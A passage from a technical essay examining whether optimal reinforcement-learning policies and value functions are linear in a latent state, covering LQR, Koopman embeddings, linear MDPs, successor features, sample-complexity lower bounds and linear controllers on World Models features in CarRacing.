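where P solves a matrix version of the equation above, the Riccati equation. As Recht points out, noise raises the cost by an amount that doesn't depend on the actions, so it doesn't change the policy. One of his test problems is the cart from the first section, except that the agent can push with any force and pays for it. With a cost of p² + u², the formula gives u = −(0.48p + 1.25v). This is close in spirit to the hand-written score p + 2v, but it brakes a little harder relative to position.

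Discounting changes K but keeps the policy linear. *A homotopic approach to policy gradients for linear quadratic regulators* (2021) notes that the best policy under discounting may not stabilise the system. For example, if x′ = 2x + u and the discount factor is 0.1, the best policy is u ≈ −0.27x, and x grows by 73% at every step because future states are given too little weight to justify stopping the growth.

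As in the first section's cart example, only the actions are linear in the state. The value function is quadratic.

### Limits on actions

Real agents can't push with unlimited force. Suppose the agent in the one-dimensional example can move by at most 1 per step. The best policy is still −0.618x when x is between −1.618 and 1.618. Further out, the agent moves by 1 towards the origin, so the policy has three straight pieces.

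If the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic, the limits on states and actions are linear and the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, then the best policy is continuous and piecewise linear (each piece may also have an offset). *Lattice piecewise affine approximation of explicit model predictive control* (2024) states this as a lemma. Within each region of the state space, the same limits are binding, so the problem has the same form as LQR with some actions or states fixed, and its solution there is linear. In explicit model-predictive control, engineers compute all the pieces in advance, so the controller only has to look up the piece for the current state.

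The policy can have many pieces. If the agent plans 10 actions, and each can be at its lower limit, upper limit or in between, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Many of these never occur, but *Error-free approximation of explicit linear MPC through lattice piecewise affine expression* (2021) describes the full calculation as extremely demanding computationally for problems with many constraints and a high-dimensional state. A person can read a policy with three pieces almost as easily as a linear one. With thousands of pieces, a person can still read the weights in any one piece, but can infer little from them about what the agent will do elsewhere.

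### Several goals

The cost in LQR has a single minimum. Suppose instead that an agent moves along a line from 0 to 4, with equal rewards at 0, 2 and 4. The dynamics are still x′ = x + u, travel carries a small penalty, and the episode ends when the agent reaches a reward. The agent should go to the nearest reward, so it should move left between 0 and 1, right between 1 and 2, left between 2 and 3, and right between 3 and 4.

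The best direction changes at positions 1, 2 and 3, so the score for "right" minus the score for "left" must change sign at all three. A linear function of position changes sign at most once. Therefore no linear readout from position gives the best policy, even though the dynamics are linear.

If an action has the highest linear score in two states, it also has the highest score in every state between them, because its lead over each other action is also linear. The states in which a linear policy chooses a given action therefore form a convex region. "Left" is best at 0.5 and at 2.5 but not at 1.5, so the best policy is not linear. The best policy for the horn in the first section is not linear either, since silence is best on both sides of the origin but not at the origin.

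Only the reward makes the policy nonlinear here. If the reward at 2 exceeds the others by more than the penalty for travelling two units, the agent should always go to 2, and the policy needs only a single threshold, at 2. The same world can therefore have a linear best policy for one reward and a nonlinear one for another.

We can make the policy linear by adding features to the latent state. If we add x² and x³, the policy can use the sign of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which is linear in x, x² and x³. This expression is negative where the agent should go left and positive where it should go right. We could instead add the position g of the chosen reward and use g − x as the score for going right. The policy is then linear in (x, g) and easy to read, but the network has to compute g before the linear readout, just as the Sokoban agent has to make its plan first.

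### A simple world with an exponentially complicated policy

With three goals the policy has four pieces. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed environments in which the number of pieces grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent has to look. They measure this by H = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Rewards much more than H steps away hardly matter. The construction works as follows:

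1. The state s is a number between 0 and 1, which we write in binary, for example 0.10110.
2. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever s is at least 1/2, which means whenever the first binary digit is 1.
3. Action 0 doubles s and drops the whole part. This deletes the first digit and moves all the others one place to the left.
4. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2⁻ᴴ, for a small fee. If digit H of the new state was 0, it becomes 1. If it was already 1, it becomes 0 and the addition carries over into earlier digits.
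5. Every digit eventually reaches first place, so the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It should pay for action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of the current state is 0.

Take H = 4 and s = 0.6875, which is 0.10110 in binary. The fifth digit is 0, so the agent should choose action 1. This leads to 0.0111, while action 0 would lead to 0.0110. The extra 1 becomes the first digit three steps later, and the reward it brings, even after discounting, is larger than the penalty for action 1.

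The fifth digit changes every time s moves by 1/32, so the best policy has 32 pieces. In general it has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces. With a discount factor of 0.99, H is 100 and the policy has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ pieces. The value function is a fractal with no slope at any point.

Dong and colleagues prove that a piecewise linear policy needs exponentially many pieces even to earn 92% of the best possible reward. If a policy uses one action across a small interval where the correct action alternates, it is wrong on about half of that interval. The agent can't avoid such intervals, because the doubling spreads its states almost evenly over the line.

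Dropping the whole part isn't linear, but a second version of the example avoids that step. It has five actions, each of which sets s′ = 2s + b for a different constant b and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1. Apart from the clipping, the dynamics are linear in the strict sense, z′ = Az + Ba. Near-optimal policies, now meaning those within 1% of the best reward, still need exponentially many pieces.

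### How much the construction matters

The construction is a worst case in several ways. At H = 100, the best policy depends on the 101st binary digit of the state, while an ordinary 32-bit number in a neural network has 24 significant binary digits. Noise much larger than 2⁻ᴴ would also scramble the digit that the agent takes a reward penalty to change. Taking the penalty would then bring no benefit, so the best policy would be to choose action 0 everywhere.

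A simple policy does tolerably well even without noise. An agent that always chooses action 0 earns a reward on half of all steps. Dong and colleagues' formula for the value function implies that this is about 74% of the best total at H = 100, so a more complex policy is needed only for the remaining quarter.

To see whether complicated policies also arise without such careful design, Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with dynamics made of a few straight pieces and a horizon of 10 steps. The best policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6% of them. With a generator they designed to make the dynamics fluctuate more, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of cases. So how common complicated policies are depends heavily on the kind of environment.

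They didn't find the problem in realistic tasks, including a simulated humanoid with varying goals, a robot hand that turns a cube, and several others. In each task, a large enough network could represent a policy that matched the best known performance. This is good evidence against an exponential blow-up in those tasks, but it doesn't show that the policies are linear, since a large network can represent a policy with very many pieces.

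Depth also helps a network represent such policies. A network with one hidden layer of d ReLU units has at most d + 1 pieces on a one-dimensional input, but with H such layers the limit is (d + 1)ᴴ. Planning helps too. Dong and colleagues show that if the agent searches k steps ahead with a dynamics model, the value function it uses at the end of the search needs only 2ᴴ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces. In both cases the simple dynamics remain useful, but the agent has to apply them repeatedly, which a single linear map can't do.

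Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, call this class of environments restrictive and prove a similar gap for a broader one. They measure a function's complexity by the size of the logic circuit needed to compute it, with a fixed limit on depth. In one example, the state is a list of n bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent is rewarded when all bits are 0. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward only from states with an even number of 1s. The value function therefore has to distinguish odd from even, which requires exponential size in a circuit of fixed depth.

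The best policy in the same example is linear, however. Let the score for flipping bits i and j be sᵢ + sⱼ, and the score for leaving the state alone (which the rules allow) be 0.5. With four 1s, the agent removes two, then the other two, and then stays put. It doesn't need to determine whether the number of 1s is odd, because in that case no action leads to a reward. A complicated value function therefore doesn't imply a complicated policy, and evidence about one can't simply replace evidence about the other.

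### Adding coordinates until the world is linear

So far we have assumed that the world is already linear, or close to it. When it isn't, Koopman methods try to make it linear by describing the state with more coordinates, as we did for policies. They track functions of the state x, such as x² or sin x, instead of x itself. The Koopman operator takes any such function g and returns the function g(f(x)), where f gives the next state. This operator is always linear, even if f is not, because the next value of g + h is the next value of g plus the next value of h.

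In general we'd have to follow infinitely many functions, but sometimes a few are enough. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, study a family of systems in continuous time that includes

dx₁/dt = μx₁ and dx₂/dt = λ(x₂ − x₁²).

If we add the coordinate y = x₁², then dy/dt = 2μy and dx₂/dt = λ(x₂ − y), so the system is exactly linear in (x₁, x₂, y). If an agent then pushes on x₂ with a quadratic cost, the problem is LQR again, and the best action is a weighted sum of x₂ and y. The policy is linear in the latent state but nonlinear in the original one, which is what advocates of linear RL hope for.

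But if the agent pushes on x₁ instead, then dy/dt = 2μy + 2x₁u. The action now multiplies the state, so the system no longer has the form that LQR requires. *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (Shang, Haseli and colleagues, 2026) proves that an exact model z′ = Az + Bu, from which a linear map recovers the original state, exists only if some change of coordinates splits the system into two parts. The first part contains all the nonlinearity and isn't affected by the actions, which act linearly on the second. Most controlled systems don't split like this, so they have no such model, even with infinitely many coordinates.

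This creates a conflict between linear dynamics and linear readout. In the three-goal task, suppose the agent can take steps of any size, and let ψ(x) be any coordinate of a latent state with dynamics z′ = Az + Bu. Taking a step u instead of standing still must then change ψ by the same amount bu wherever the agent is. So

ψ(x + u) − ψ(x) = bu for every x and u,

which is true only if ψ is a straight line. Every latent state with linear dynamics is therefore just position again, perhaps several times over, and we already know that no linear readout from position gives the best policy. In this task, an agent can have a latent state with exactly linear dynamics or one with a linear best policy, but not both.

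The conflict disappears if we relax the requirement and let each action have its own matrix, so that z′ = A(u)z. With z = (1, x, x², x³), the next value of x² is x² + 2ux + u², which is linear in z for any fixed u, and so is the next value of x³. These four features also give a linear best policy. According to *System Norm Regularization Methods for Koopman Operator Approximation* (2021), a related form that multiplies actions by functions of the state can represent all systems in which the action enters linearly, and these are very common in practice. However, the LQR derivation no longer applies, so a linear best policy isn't guaranteed. We got one in the three-goal task because we chose the features to produce it.

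Engineers often use z′ = Az + Bu anyway, as an approximation. *Linear predictors for nonlinear dynamical systems* (2016) uses such a model for model-predictive control and leaves the action untransformed, so that linear limits on the action stay linear. The resulting policy's performance depends on how long the model's predictions stay accurate.

### One coordinate per state

If we allow a separate matrix for each action and as many coordinates as we like, every finite MDP is linear. Take the one-hot code, in which state i is a vector with a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. Let A(a) be the matrix whose column i lists the probabilities of each next state after action a in state i. Multiplying A(a) by the code for state i picks out column i, so

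expected z′ = A(a)z.

If the environment is deterministic, this gives the next state exactly. For the policy, let W be a matrix with one row per action and one column per state, with a 1 where the action is best in that state and 0 elsewhere. Then Wz gives the best action the highest score in every state. If we fill W with the optimal Q-values instead, the values are also linear in z.

This works for the horn, for the three goals on a grid, and for chess. Every finite environment therefore has some latent state that makes both the dynamics and the best policy linear, so we learn nothing about a particular environment from knowing that one exists. Nor does it help anyone interpret the policy. For Sokoban's 38 million arrangements and four moves, W would have about 150 million entries. Each would concern a single arrangement, so learning the right move in one arrangement would not help with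 any other.

(The one-hot code also limits a claim by Brunton and colleagues, that a finite linear model can't contain the original state if the system has several separate resting points. A finite environment can have any number of states that never change, and its one-hot dynamics are still linear. Their argument is about systems with continuous states.)

The claim that a policy is linear in the latent state is informative only if the latent state has far fewer dimensions than there are states, or if the linear policy generalises. Researchers can check generalisation by fitting the readout on some states and testing it on others. With a one-hot code, the fitted readout would do no better than chance on states it hadn't seen. If a latent state has 4,096 coordinates and the activations for 4,000 states are linearly independent, then every policy on those states has a linear readout that reproduces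 it, so a perfect fit to them would be as uninformative as one from a one-hot code.

### When the second step is true

The best policy is exactly linear if the latent state has the dynamics z′ = Az + Bu, the cost is quadratic in z and u, and nothing limits the actions. This also holds for agents that can't see the whole state, if all noise is Gaussian. Such an agent keeps a running estimate of the state, which it can update linearly, and multiplies the estimate by the same matrix K that it would apply to the true state.

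The conditions also hold approximately when an agent only has to stay near one operating point, as when a robot keeps its balance or a controller holds a temperature. Smooth dynamics look linear over a small enough range, and a smooth cost looks quadratic near its minimum. Recht adds that many systems are linear over the range where people want to use them, partly because engineers work very hard to make them so. We should therefore expect nearly linear policies in these tasks, as long as disturbances are small enough that the agent rarely reaches its action limits.

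When an agent chooses among a few separate actions, whether a linear policy is enough depends less on the dynamics than on the shape of the regions in which each action is best. With two actions, a linear policy is enough if a flat boundary in the latent space separates the states where one action is best from those where the other is. With more actions, each region must be convex, and one set of linear scores must be able to produce all the regions together. Tasks in which the agent has to choose between distant goals, or take an action only in a narrow range of states, usually don't meet these conditions in the variables that describe the world.

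The best policy can be linear in other variables if the earlier layers of the network have already worked out which goal to pursue. But a network of manageable size probably can't compute such variables for every environment. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs environments from logic puzzles in which very simple circuits can compute the dynamics and rewards, but computing the best policy is NP-complete. If a network of manageable size could always turn the state of such an environment into features in which the best policy is linear, the network and its linear readout would solve NP-complete problems efficiently, which almost all complexity theorists believe is impossible.

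## Whether a linear policy or value function makes learning easy

According to the third step of the argument, if the policy is linear in the latent state, RL only has to learn a linear function. But even when a linear policy is optimal, the agent has to find its weights by trial and error, and we can measure how hard this is by the number of episodes it takes. Theorists usually call a problem tractable if this number grows polynomially, like d³H⁴ for d features and H steps per episode, and intractable if it grows exponentially, like 2ᴴ.

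### Linear MDPs

Learning is tractable if the environment's transition probabilities are linear in the features. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study this case. Let φ(s, a) be a list of d numbers that describes taking action a in state s. (To give each action its own weights on a latent state z, we can put z in the block of φ that belongs to action a and zeros in the other blocks.) A linear MDP is an environment in which

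P(s′|s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s′) and r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ.

The agent knows φ but not μ or θ. For example, there might be d fixed probability distributions over next states, with φ(s, a) giving the probability that the next state is drawn from each one when the agent takes action a in state s.

In a linear MDP, the Q-values of every policy are linear in φ. If V(s′) is the policy's value from the next state onwards, then

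Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a)V(s′) = φ(s, a)·[θ + Σ μ(s′)V(s′)].

The expression in brackets is the same for all states and actions, so it is a fixed list of d weights. We assumed nothing about V, so this works for any policy, however complicated.

Jin and colleagues' algorithm starts at the last step of the episode and works backwards. At each step, it uses ridge regression to fit weights that predict the reward plus the highest estimated Q-value at the next step. Then it adds a bonus to the estimated Q-values of actions whose features point in directions with little data, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The bonus makes the agent explore until it has enough data in every direction that might matter.

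The total reward lost during training, compared with the best policy, is provably at most about √(d³H³T) after T steps. Dividing by the number of episodes, K = T/H, gives an average loss of √(d³H⁴/K) per episode, so the average loss falls below ε within d³H⁴/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. This number doesn't depend on how many states there are, so the guarantee also covers environments with infinitely many.

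A polynomial bound can still be large. For a latent state with 4,096 dimensions, d³ is about 69 billion. But the d³ comes from an upper bound, and the lower bound that Jin and colleagues cite grows only in proportion to d, so the actual requirement could be far smaller.

The guarantee is also useful only if the transitions are very close to linear. If the true transition probabilities differ from linear ones by at most ζ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the agent may lose about ζdH² more reward per episode. An episode's total reward is at most H, so the guarantee is uninformative unless ζ is below about 1/(dH). With d = 4,096 and H = 100, ζ must be below about 1/400,000.

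### Linear dynamics don't give a linear MDP

The cart's latent state (p, v) has linear dynamics, but this doesn't make the cart a linear MDP with two features. Suppose a deterministic environment has N states that the agent can reach in one step from some state. A table of its transition probabilities, with one row per state and action, contains N different one-hot rows, which are linearly independent. In a linear MDP every row is a linear function of φ(s, a), so φ needs at least N entries. Sokoban would need about as many features as it has arrangements, which is no improvement on the one-hot code.

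Jin and colleagues point out that their proof only needs the expected next value to be linear in φ for the value functions that the algorithm might use, which is a weaker condition than fully linear transitions. A compact code could meet this condition in a deterministic environment, but we'd have to check it for each environment.

Noise can also help. Dai's *Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* shows that nonlinear dynamics with added Gaussian noise have exactly this linear structure. However, the structure generally requires infinitely many features, so a practical method has to approximate them with a finite number.

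The probes in the earlier sections therefore don't test whether next-state probabilities, or at least expected next values, are linear in the features, and that linearity is what makes learning tractable here.

### Successor features

Linearity also helps when the reward changes but the environment's rules don't. Barreto and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = φ·w. For a fixed policy, the successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted totals of each feature from now on. Since the reward is a weighted sum of the features at every step, the value is the same weighted sum of their totals:

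Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w.

One example has three rooms in a row, A, B and C. A is empty, B has a puddle and C has food. The discount is 0.5 per step, and φ lists food first and water second. Under one policy the agent always moves right and stays in C once there, and under another it never moves.

| Room | φ | ψ when going right | ψ when staying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
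| B | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| C | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

An agent in C collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 units of food. An agent going right from B gets (0, 1) now and half of C's total later, for a total of (1, 1). From A it gets half of B's total.

If food is worth 3 and water −1, going right has a value of 1 from A, 2 from B and 6 from C. If food is instead worth 1 and water −4, the values become −1.5, −3 and 2, and the agent can compute them without taking another step. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) says the agent can evaluate the policy "instantaneously" under any reward that is linear in the features.

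The agent can also combine the two policies. In each state, it takes the action with the highest Q-value under any policy it knows, which Barreto and colleagues call generalised policy improvement. Under the new weights, staying in A is worth 0, which is better than −1.5, so it should stay there. Staying in B is worth −8, so there it should go right. Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as each of the policies it draws on. They also bound its shortfall from the best policy by a term that grows with the distance between the new reward weights and the closest ones the agent has trained on. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) describes the method as transfer learning.

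But only the value of a fixed policy is linear in w. The best value is the maximum of ψ·w over all policies, which isn't linear. The agent also may not know the policy that achieves it. In a longer corridor with the only reward two rooms to the left, an agent that has learned only "go right" and "stay" has no reason to step left, because both policies would still earn no reward from the next room.

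The reward also has to be linear in the features. The cart's reward, −p², isn't linear in (p, v), so the features would have to include p² as well. The agent still has to learn ψ from experience for each policy, much as it would learn a value function, but with one prediction per feature.

### From successor features to a world model

Successor features can contain a world model. If we give each room a one-hot code, ψ lists the expected discounted visits to A, B and C. For the policy that goes right, ψ is (1, 0.5, 0.5) from A, (0, 1, 1) from B and (0, 0, 2) from C. The list for A is A's code, (1, 0, 0), plus half the list for the next room. Subtracting A's code and doubling the rest gives (0, 1, 1), which is the list for B, so going right from A must lead to B.

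Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a method for learning a latent state. In their linear successor feature model, ψ is itself a linear function of the latent state, ψ(s, a) = F(a)z, with one matrix for each action. If z′ is the expected next latent state and F̄ is the average of the matrices under the policy, then

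F(a)z = z + γF̄z′.

If F̄ is invertible, we can solve this for z′ to get z′ = A(a)z, so the agent has learned linear dynamics with a separate matrix for each action.

Lehnert and Littman distinguish value-predictive latent states, which contain enough information to compute the values of one policy, from reward-predictive ones, which contain enough to predict the expected rewards after any sequence of actions. They show that learning their model is equivalent to learning a linear model with reward-predictive latent states, first for one-hot latent states and then under looser assumptions. A reward-predictive latent state can also be reused for tasks with different rewards and transitions, as long as the same states remain interchangeable. In their experiments, agents that reused one needed less data than agents that treated every state separately.

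This result supports the linear-RL argument, but it requires more than a linear policy or value function. The expected future of every coordinate of z must be linear in z.

### A linear policy that takes a million tries to find

If we assume only that the best policy is linear, learning can still be infeasible. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove this with a binary tree. The agent starts at the root and turns left or right at every step until it reaches a leaf. One leaf gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0.

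With 20 turns, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. The best policy is a list of 20 turns, such as "left, right, right, …". If the latent state is a one-hot code for the step number, this policy is linear, with 20 weights, each +1 for left or −1 for right. But in each unsuccessful episode the agent learns only that one leaf is empty, so it has to try about half a million leaves on average before it finds the reward.

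The problem is already linear RL, since the agent only has to learn a linear function of given features. Even a perfect world model wouldn't make learning easy. In Du and colleagues' setting, the agent knows all the transitions in advance, so the only unknown is where the reward is.

In the simple tree, most states are worthless whatever the agent does, which might make it an unfair test. Du and colleagues therefore also construct a version in which every state has a unique best action, clearly better than the alternative, and the linear policy separates the two actions by a margin. Such a margin makes a linear classifier much easier to learn in supervised learning, but the agent still needs a number of episodes that grows like the smaller of 2ᴴ and 2ᵈ.

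Either of two changes would make the original tree easy to learn. If every correct turn earned its own reward, one episode would be enough, because the agent could turn left at each step and see which turns were rewarded. If the agent could instead watch an expert play one episode, it could copy all 20 turns. More generally, Du and colleagues note that imitating an expert takes only polynomially many samples when a linear policy is optimal.

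The tree affects the third step of the argument but not the fourth, because a policy can be easy to inspect even if it was extremely hard to learn. Once an agent has found the 20 weights, a person can read them, and can change one to see the agent turn the other way.

### Linear values can also be hard to learn

Linear Q-values contain more information than a linear policy, but they may not help more when the values are only approximately linear. Du and colleagues give every state in the tree a random unit vector as its features. With many dimensions, these vectors are nearly perpendicular. If the weights at each level equal the vector of the state on the path to the reward, the predicted value is 1 for that state and close to 0 for all others, which is nearly correct. But the agent can't find these weights without knowing which state is on the path.

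This lower bound grows like exp(dδ²/16), where d is the number of features and δ is the largest error in the linear values, until it reaches the number of states or 2ᴴ. With 4,096 features, the exponential is about 9 million for an error of 0.25 but only 13 for an error of 0.1. The bound is therefore a serious concern only when the linear approximation is crude.

Du and colleagues emphasise that almost any choice of features gives a hard problem in this construction. The tree is hard whatever the features are, so this shows only that features can't make a hidden reward easy to find. It doesn't show that features learned by real networks usually lead to hard problems.

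They left open whether exactly linear values for the best policy would be enough. The plain tree can't settle this, because values that are exactly 1 on one path and 0 elsewhere would need a separate feature for each possible leaf. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, found a cleverer construction and proved that the answer is no. It works roughly like this:

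1. There are exponentially many actions, and each has its own nearly perpendicular feature vector.
2. One hidden action is the best in every state. Taking it gives a reward and effectively ends the game.
3. Any other action leads one level further down a tree, where the same choice comes up again with smaller rewards.
4. At the last level, the other actions also give random rewards, but so rarely that they reveal almost nothing about which action is best.

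An agent can look for the best action by trying the actions one by one, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d, or by sampling the random rewards at the bottom level. If rewards shrink by half at each level, then after 20 levels the signal is about a million times weaker, and the agent needs on the order of a million samples to detect it. Weisz and colleagues choose how fast the rewards shrink so that the Q-values stay exactly linear throughout, while the best action at the start is still better than any other by at least 0.25.

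This applies even to an agent with a simulator, which can try any action in any state without getting there first. Only the rewards at the bottom are random. If they were deterministic too, an earlier result by Wen and Van Roy would apply, and an agent could act optimally in all but d episodes.

A simulator does help if the best action in every state beats the alternatives by at least a fixed amount. Du and colleagues show that an agent with a simulator then needs only polynomially many samples. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) proves that an agent without one may still need exponentially many when that gap is 1/24. The difference is entirely due to the number of samples needed to reach informative states.

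The main results are:

| What is linear in the given features | Other conditions | Samples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best policy, with a margin | known transitions | exponential |
| Best Q-values, exactly | simulator | exponential |
| Best Q-values, exactly | deterministic transitions and rewards | polynomial |
| Every policy's Q-values, exactly | simulator | polynomial |
| Transitions and rewards | none | polynomial |

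### Why a linear MDP has no hidden leaf

In a linear MDP, the agent can use what it learns about some state-action pairs to predict what can happen after others. If the features of a new pair are a weighted sum of the features of pairs the agent has already tried, then the new pair's next-state probabilities are the same weighted sum of the earlier pairs' probabilities. So if none of the earlier pairs could lead to some state, the new pair can't lead there either.

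With d features, each step has at most d linearly independent state-action pairs. Once the agent has tried these often enough, it has no undiscovered states left to find. The tree is different because only one sequence of turns reaches each leaf. We would need at least a million features to write it as a linear MDP.

Linear transitions also keep the regression reliable. The algorithm fits weights to a target that depends on its own value estimates for the next step. In a linear MDP, the expected target is linear in φ even when those estimates are wrong. If only the optimal Q-values are linear, the targets during training may not be, and errors can grow as the algorithm works backwards. Jin and colleagues prove a partial converse. The transitions must be linear if every state has at least two actions with different features and updating a linear value estimate gives another linear one under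 every policy.

The conditions that make linear RL tractable are therefore mostly about the environment and the reward. Probing a trained policy can't show whether these conditions hold, because the same linear policy might be optimal both in an environment where learning is easy and in one where it is hard.

### When the agent must also learn its latent state

So far the agent has known the features from the start. A network that learns from images has to find them as well. In *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*, Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024) study how many more samples this takes. They assume that each observation can come from only one latent state, and that the agent has a list of N candidate decoders, one of which is correct. If the agent had labelled examples, learning the decoder would be an ordinary classification problem, and the number of examples needed would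 grow only like log N. They ask whether RL can also succeed with a number of samples polynomial in log N and in the number needed when the latent states are visible.

A linear policy or value function often does not make learning easy. One construction has N trees, each with N leaves. Every episode starts at the root of a random tree, and the agent gets a reward if the number of the leaf it reaches matches the number of the tree. The agent knows these rules, but the tree numbers it sees are all shifted by the same unknown amount.

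If the agent could see the latent states, it would need no training. With the shift, each episode tests only one possibility. For N = 1,024, the agent needs about 500 episodes on average, while a single labelled example would reveal the answer. In general, Amortila and colleagues prove that the number of episodes must grow at least as fast as N/log N.

They then work out which types of environment remain tractable:

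- Environments with a small number of latent states do.
- Linear MDPs do too, but the cost now depends on the number of actions, which it didn't when the features were known.
- Environments where only the optimal values are linear don't, even under conditions that make them tractable with known features.

Amortila and colleagues explain the last result as a vicious circle. An agent needs a good representation to use linear values, but linear values alone give it too little information to learn one.

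The paper also gives two ways around the problem. In the first, the agent sees the true latent states only after each training episode ends. Any algorithm that works on the latent states then also works on the observations. For a typical algorithm, the number of episodes grows like H log N/ε⁵.

The second way is a form of self-prediction, in which the agent learns a decoder and a latent model together. Rewards normally rule out the constant code, but not if the agent sees none until it reaches a distant goal. Amortila and colleagues therefore add a preference for models that predict high rewards, which pushes the agent to explore. Their guarantee needs further assumptions, and for a typical algorithm the bound on the number of episodes grows like 1/ε¹⁴, where ε is the acceptable loss. Halving ε multiplies the bound by about 16,000, compared with 4 for a linear MDP with known features. They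 don't know whether the method can be implemented efficiently.

### Whether pretraining has already paid the cost

A pretrained network, however, has its representation before RL starts. The argument is most plausible for such networks, which may learn the decoder during pretraining, when data are easier to obtain.

Some theory supports this reply. Dai describes several ways to learn linear-MDP features by prediction. One uses a contrastive loss to train the features to distinguish the actual next state from randomly chosen ones. Another factorises the transition probabilities by singular value decomposition, which also connects the method to successor features. Dai notes that if the agent learns the features while exploring, they keep changing, so it is unclear whether the exploration bonus still works. Pretrained features that stay fixed would avoid this problem.

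But an agent that has learned to predict its environment may still have to explore to find the reward. In Du and colleagues' tree, the agent already knows every transition, so learning to predict better wouldn't help it find the reward. In Amortila and colleagues' construction, all the trees look alike and each is equally likely at the start, so the observations are the same for every shift. A network could learn to predict them perfectly without learning which leaf to choose.

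Pretraining can reduce the exploration that RL needs if the pretraining data include good behaviour. Suppose a network was pretrained on many descriptions of similar trees and initially has a 90% chance of making each of the 20 turns correctly. It then finds the reward in 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of episodes, while a network that turns at random finds it in about one in a million. RL after pretraining could therefore be easy because the initial policy is already fairly good, and this calculation would be the same if the policy were a highly nonlinear function of the latent state.

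## Experiments with linear policies and value functions on learned features

The theorems don't establish how often a linear policy or value function is good enough in practice. To test this directly, researchers restrict the policy or value function to be linear in a network's learned features and measure how much reward the agent collects.

### A linear driver on a learned world model

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a linear policy on learned features in CarRacing, a top-down driving game with a new random track in every run. The agent sees the screen and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. It solves the game if it averages at least 900 points over 100 consecutive runs.

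Their agent has three parts, which learn one after the other:

1. An image encoder compresses each frame into a code z of 32 numbers. It learns by reconstructing frames from 10,000 runs in which the agent acted at random.
2. A recurrent network with a memory h learns from the same runs to predict the next z from the current z, the action and h.
3. A controller sets the action to W[z, h] + b, which is linear in the image code and the memory.

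Only the controller learns from reward. It has 867 parameters, while the other two parts together have about 4.8 million. Each of the three actions has one offset and 288 weights, 32 for z and 256 for h. Ha and Schmidhuber found these weights with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variations of the controller and moves towards those that score best.

This is very close to the design in the linear-RL argument. The table gives average scores, with the spread over 100 runs:

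| Input to the controller | Controller | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| z | linear | 632 ± 251 |
| z | one hidden layer | 788 ± 141 |
| z and h | linear | 906 ± 21 |

The linear controller with both inputs solved the game, and Ha and Schmidhuber knew of no earlier agent that had done so. The best previous score on the game's leaderboard was 838.

A good policy doesn't seem to be linear in the image code z alone, because adding a hidden layer to the controller raises the score by 156 points. Giving the linear controller the memory h as well as z raises it by 274 points. Some of that gain probably comes from extra information, since z describes a single frame and a driver needs to know how fast the car is moving. Ha and Schmidhuber's table has no controller with a hidden layer on both z and h, so we can't tell whether keeping the policy linear lowered the score once the memory was available.

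*Convolutional Reservoir Computing for World Models* (2019) lists a score of 870 ± 120 for a version of the agent whose recurrent network has random weights. The untrained network therefore provides 238 of the 274 points. Training it to predict adds the other 36 and makes the driving much more reliable.

The same paper tests a controller that has no memory and receives the output of a convolutional network with fixed random weights. It scored 864 ± 79, far above the linear controller on the learned image code. One plausible reason is that the random features retain more of the image than 32 numbers can. These scores come from different groups, so small differences between them mean little. But the random-feature result serves as a control, as an untrained network does for probes. It shows that a single layer of weights on fixed features can drive this car from pixels, and that the features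 hardly need to come from a learned world model.

The controller has only 867 parameters, but it isn't readable either, because its weights apply to 288 unlabeled numbers. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019) uses an even smaller linear policy for CarRacing, which acts on the 10 hidden units of a very small world model. With three actions, such a policy needs only 33 parameters.

That world model passes a 16-number image code through one hidden layer of 10 units. The ordinary policy network in the same experiment also has 16 inputs and one hidden layer of 10 units, followed by 3 outputs. The "linear policy on a world model" and the "nonlinear policy" therefore have the same form, and differ only in how their hidden layer is trained. We'd have to know what the 10 units represent before we could learn anything about the policy from the 33 parameters.

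### Pretrained codes and nonlinear policies

A pretrained code can speed up RL even if the policy on top of it is nonlinear. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained agents to pick up an object with a simulated robot arm. Some agents learned from camera images, and others learned from the codes of an image encoder pretrained on 10,000 images.

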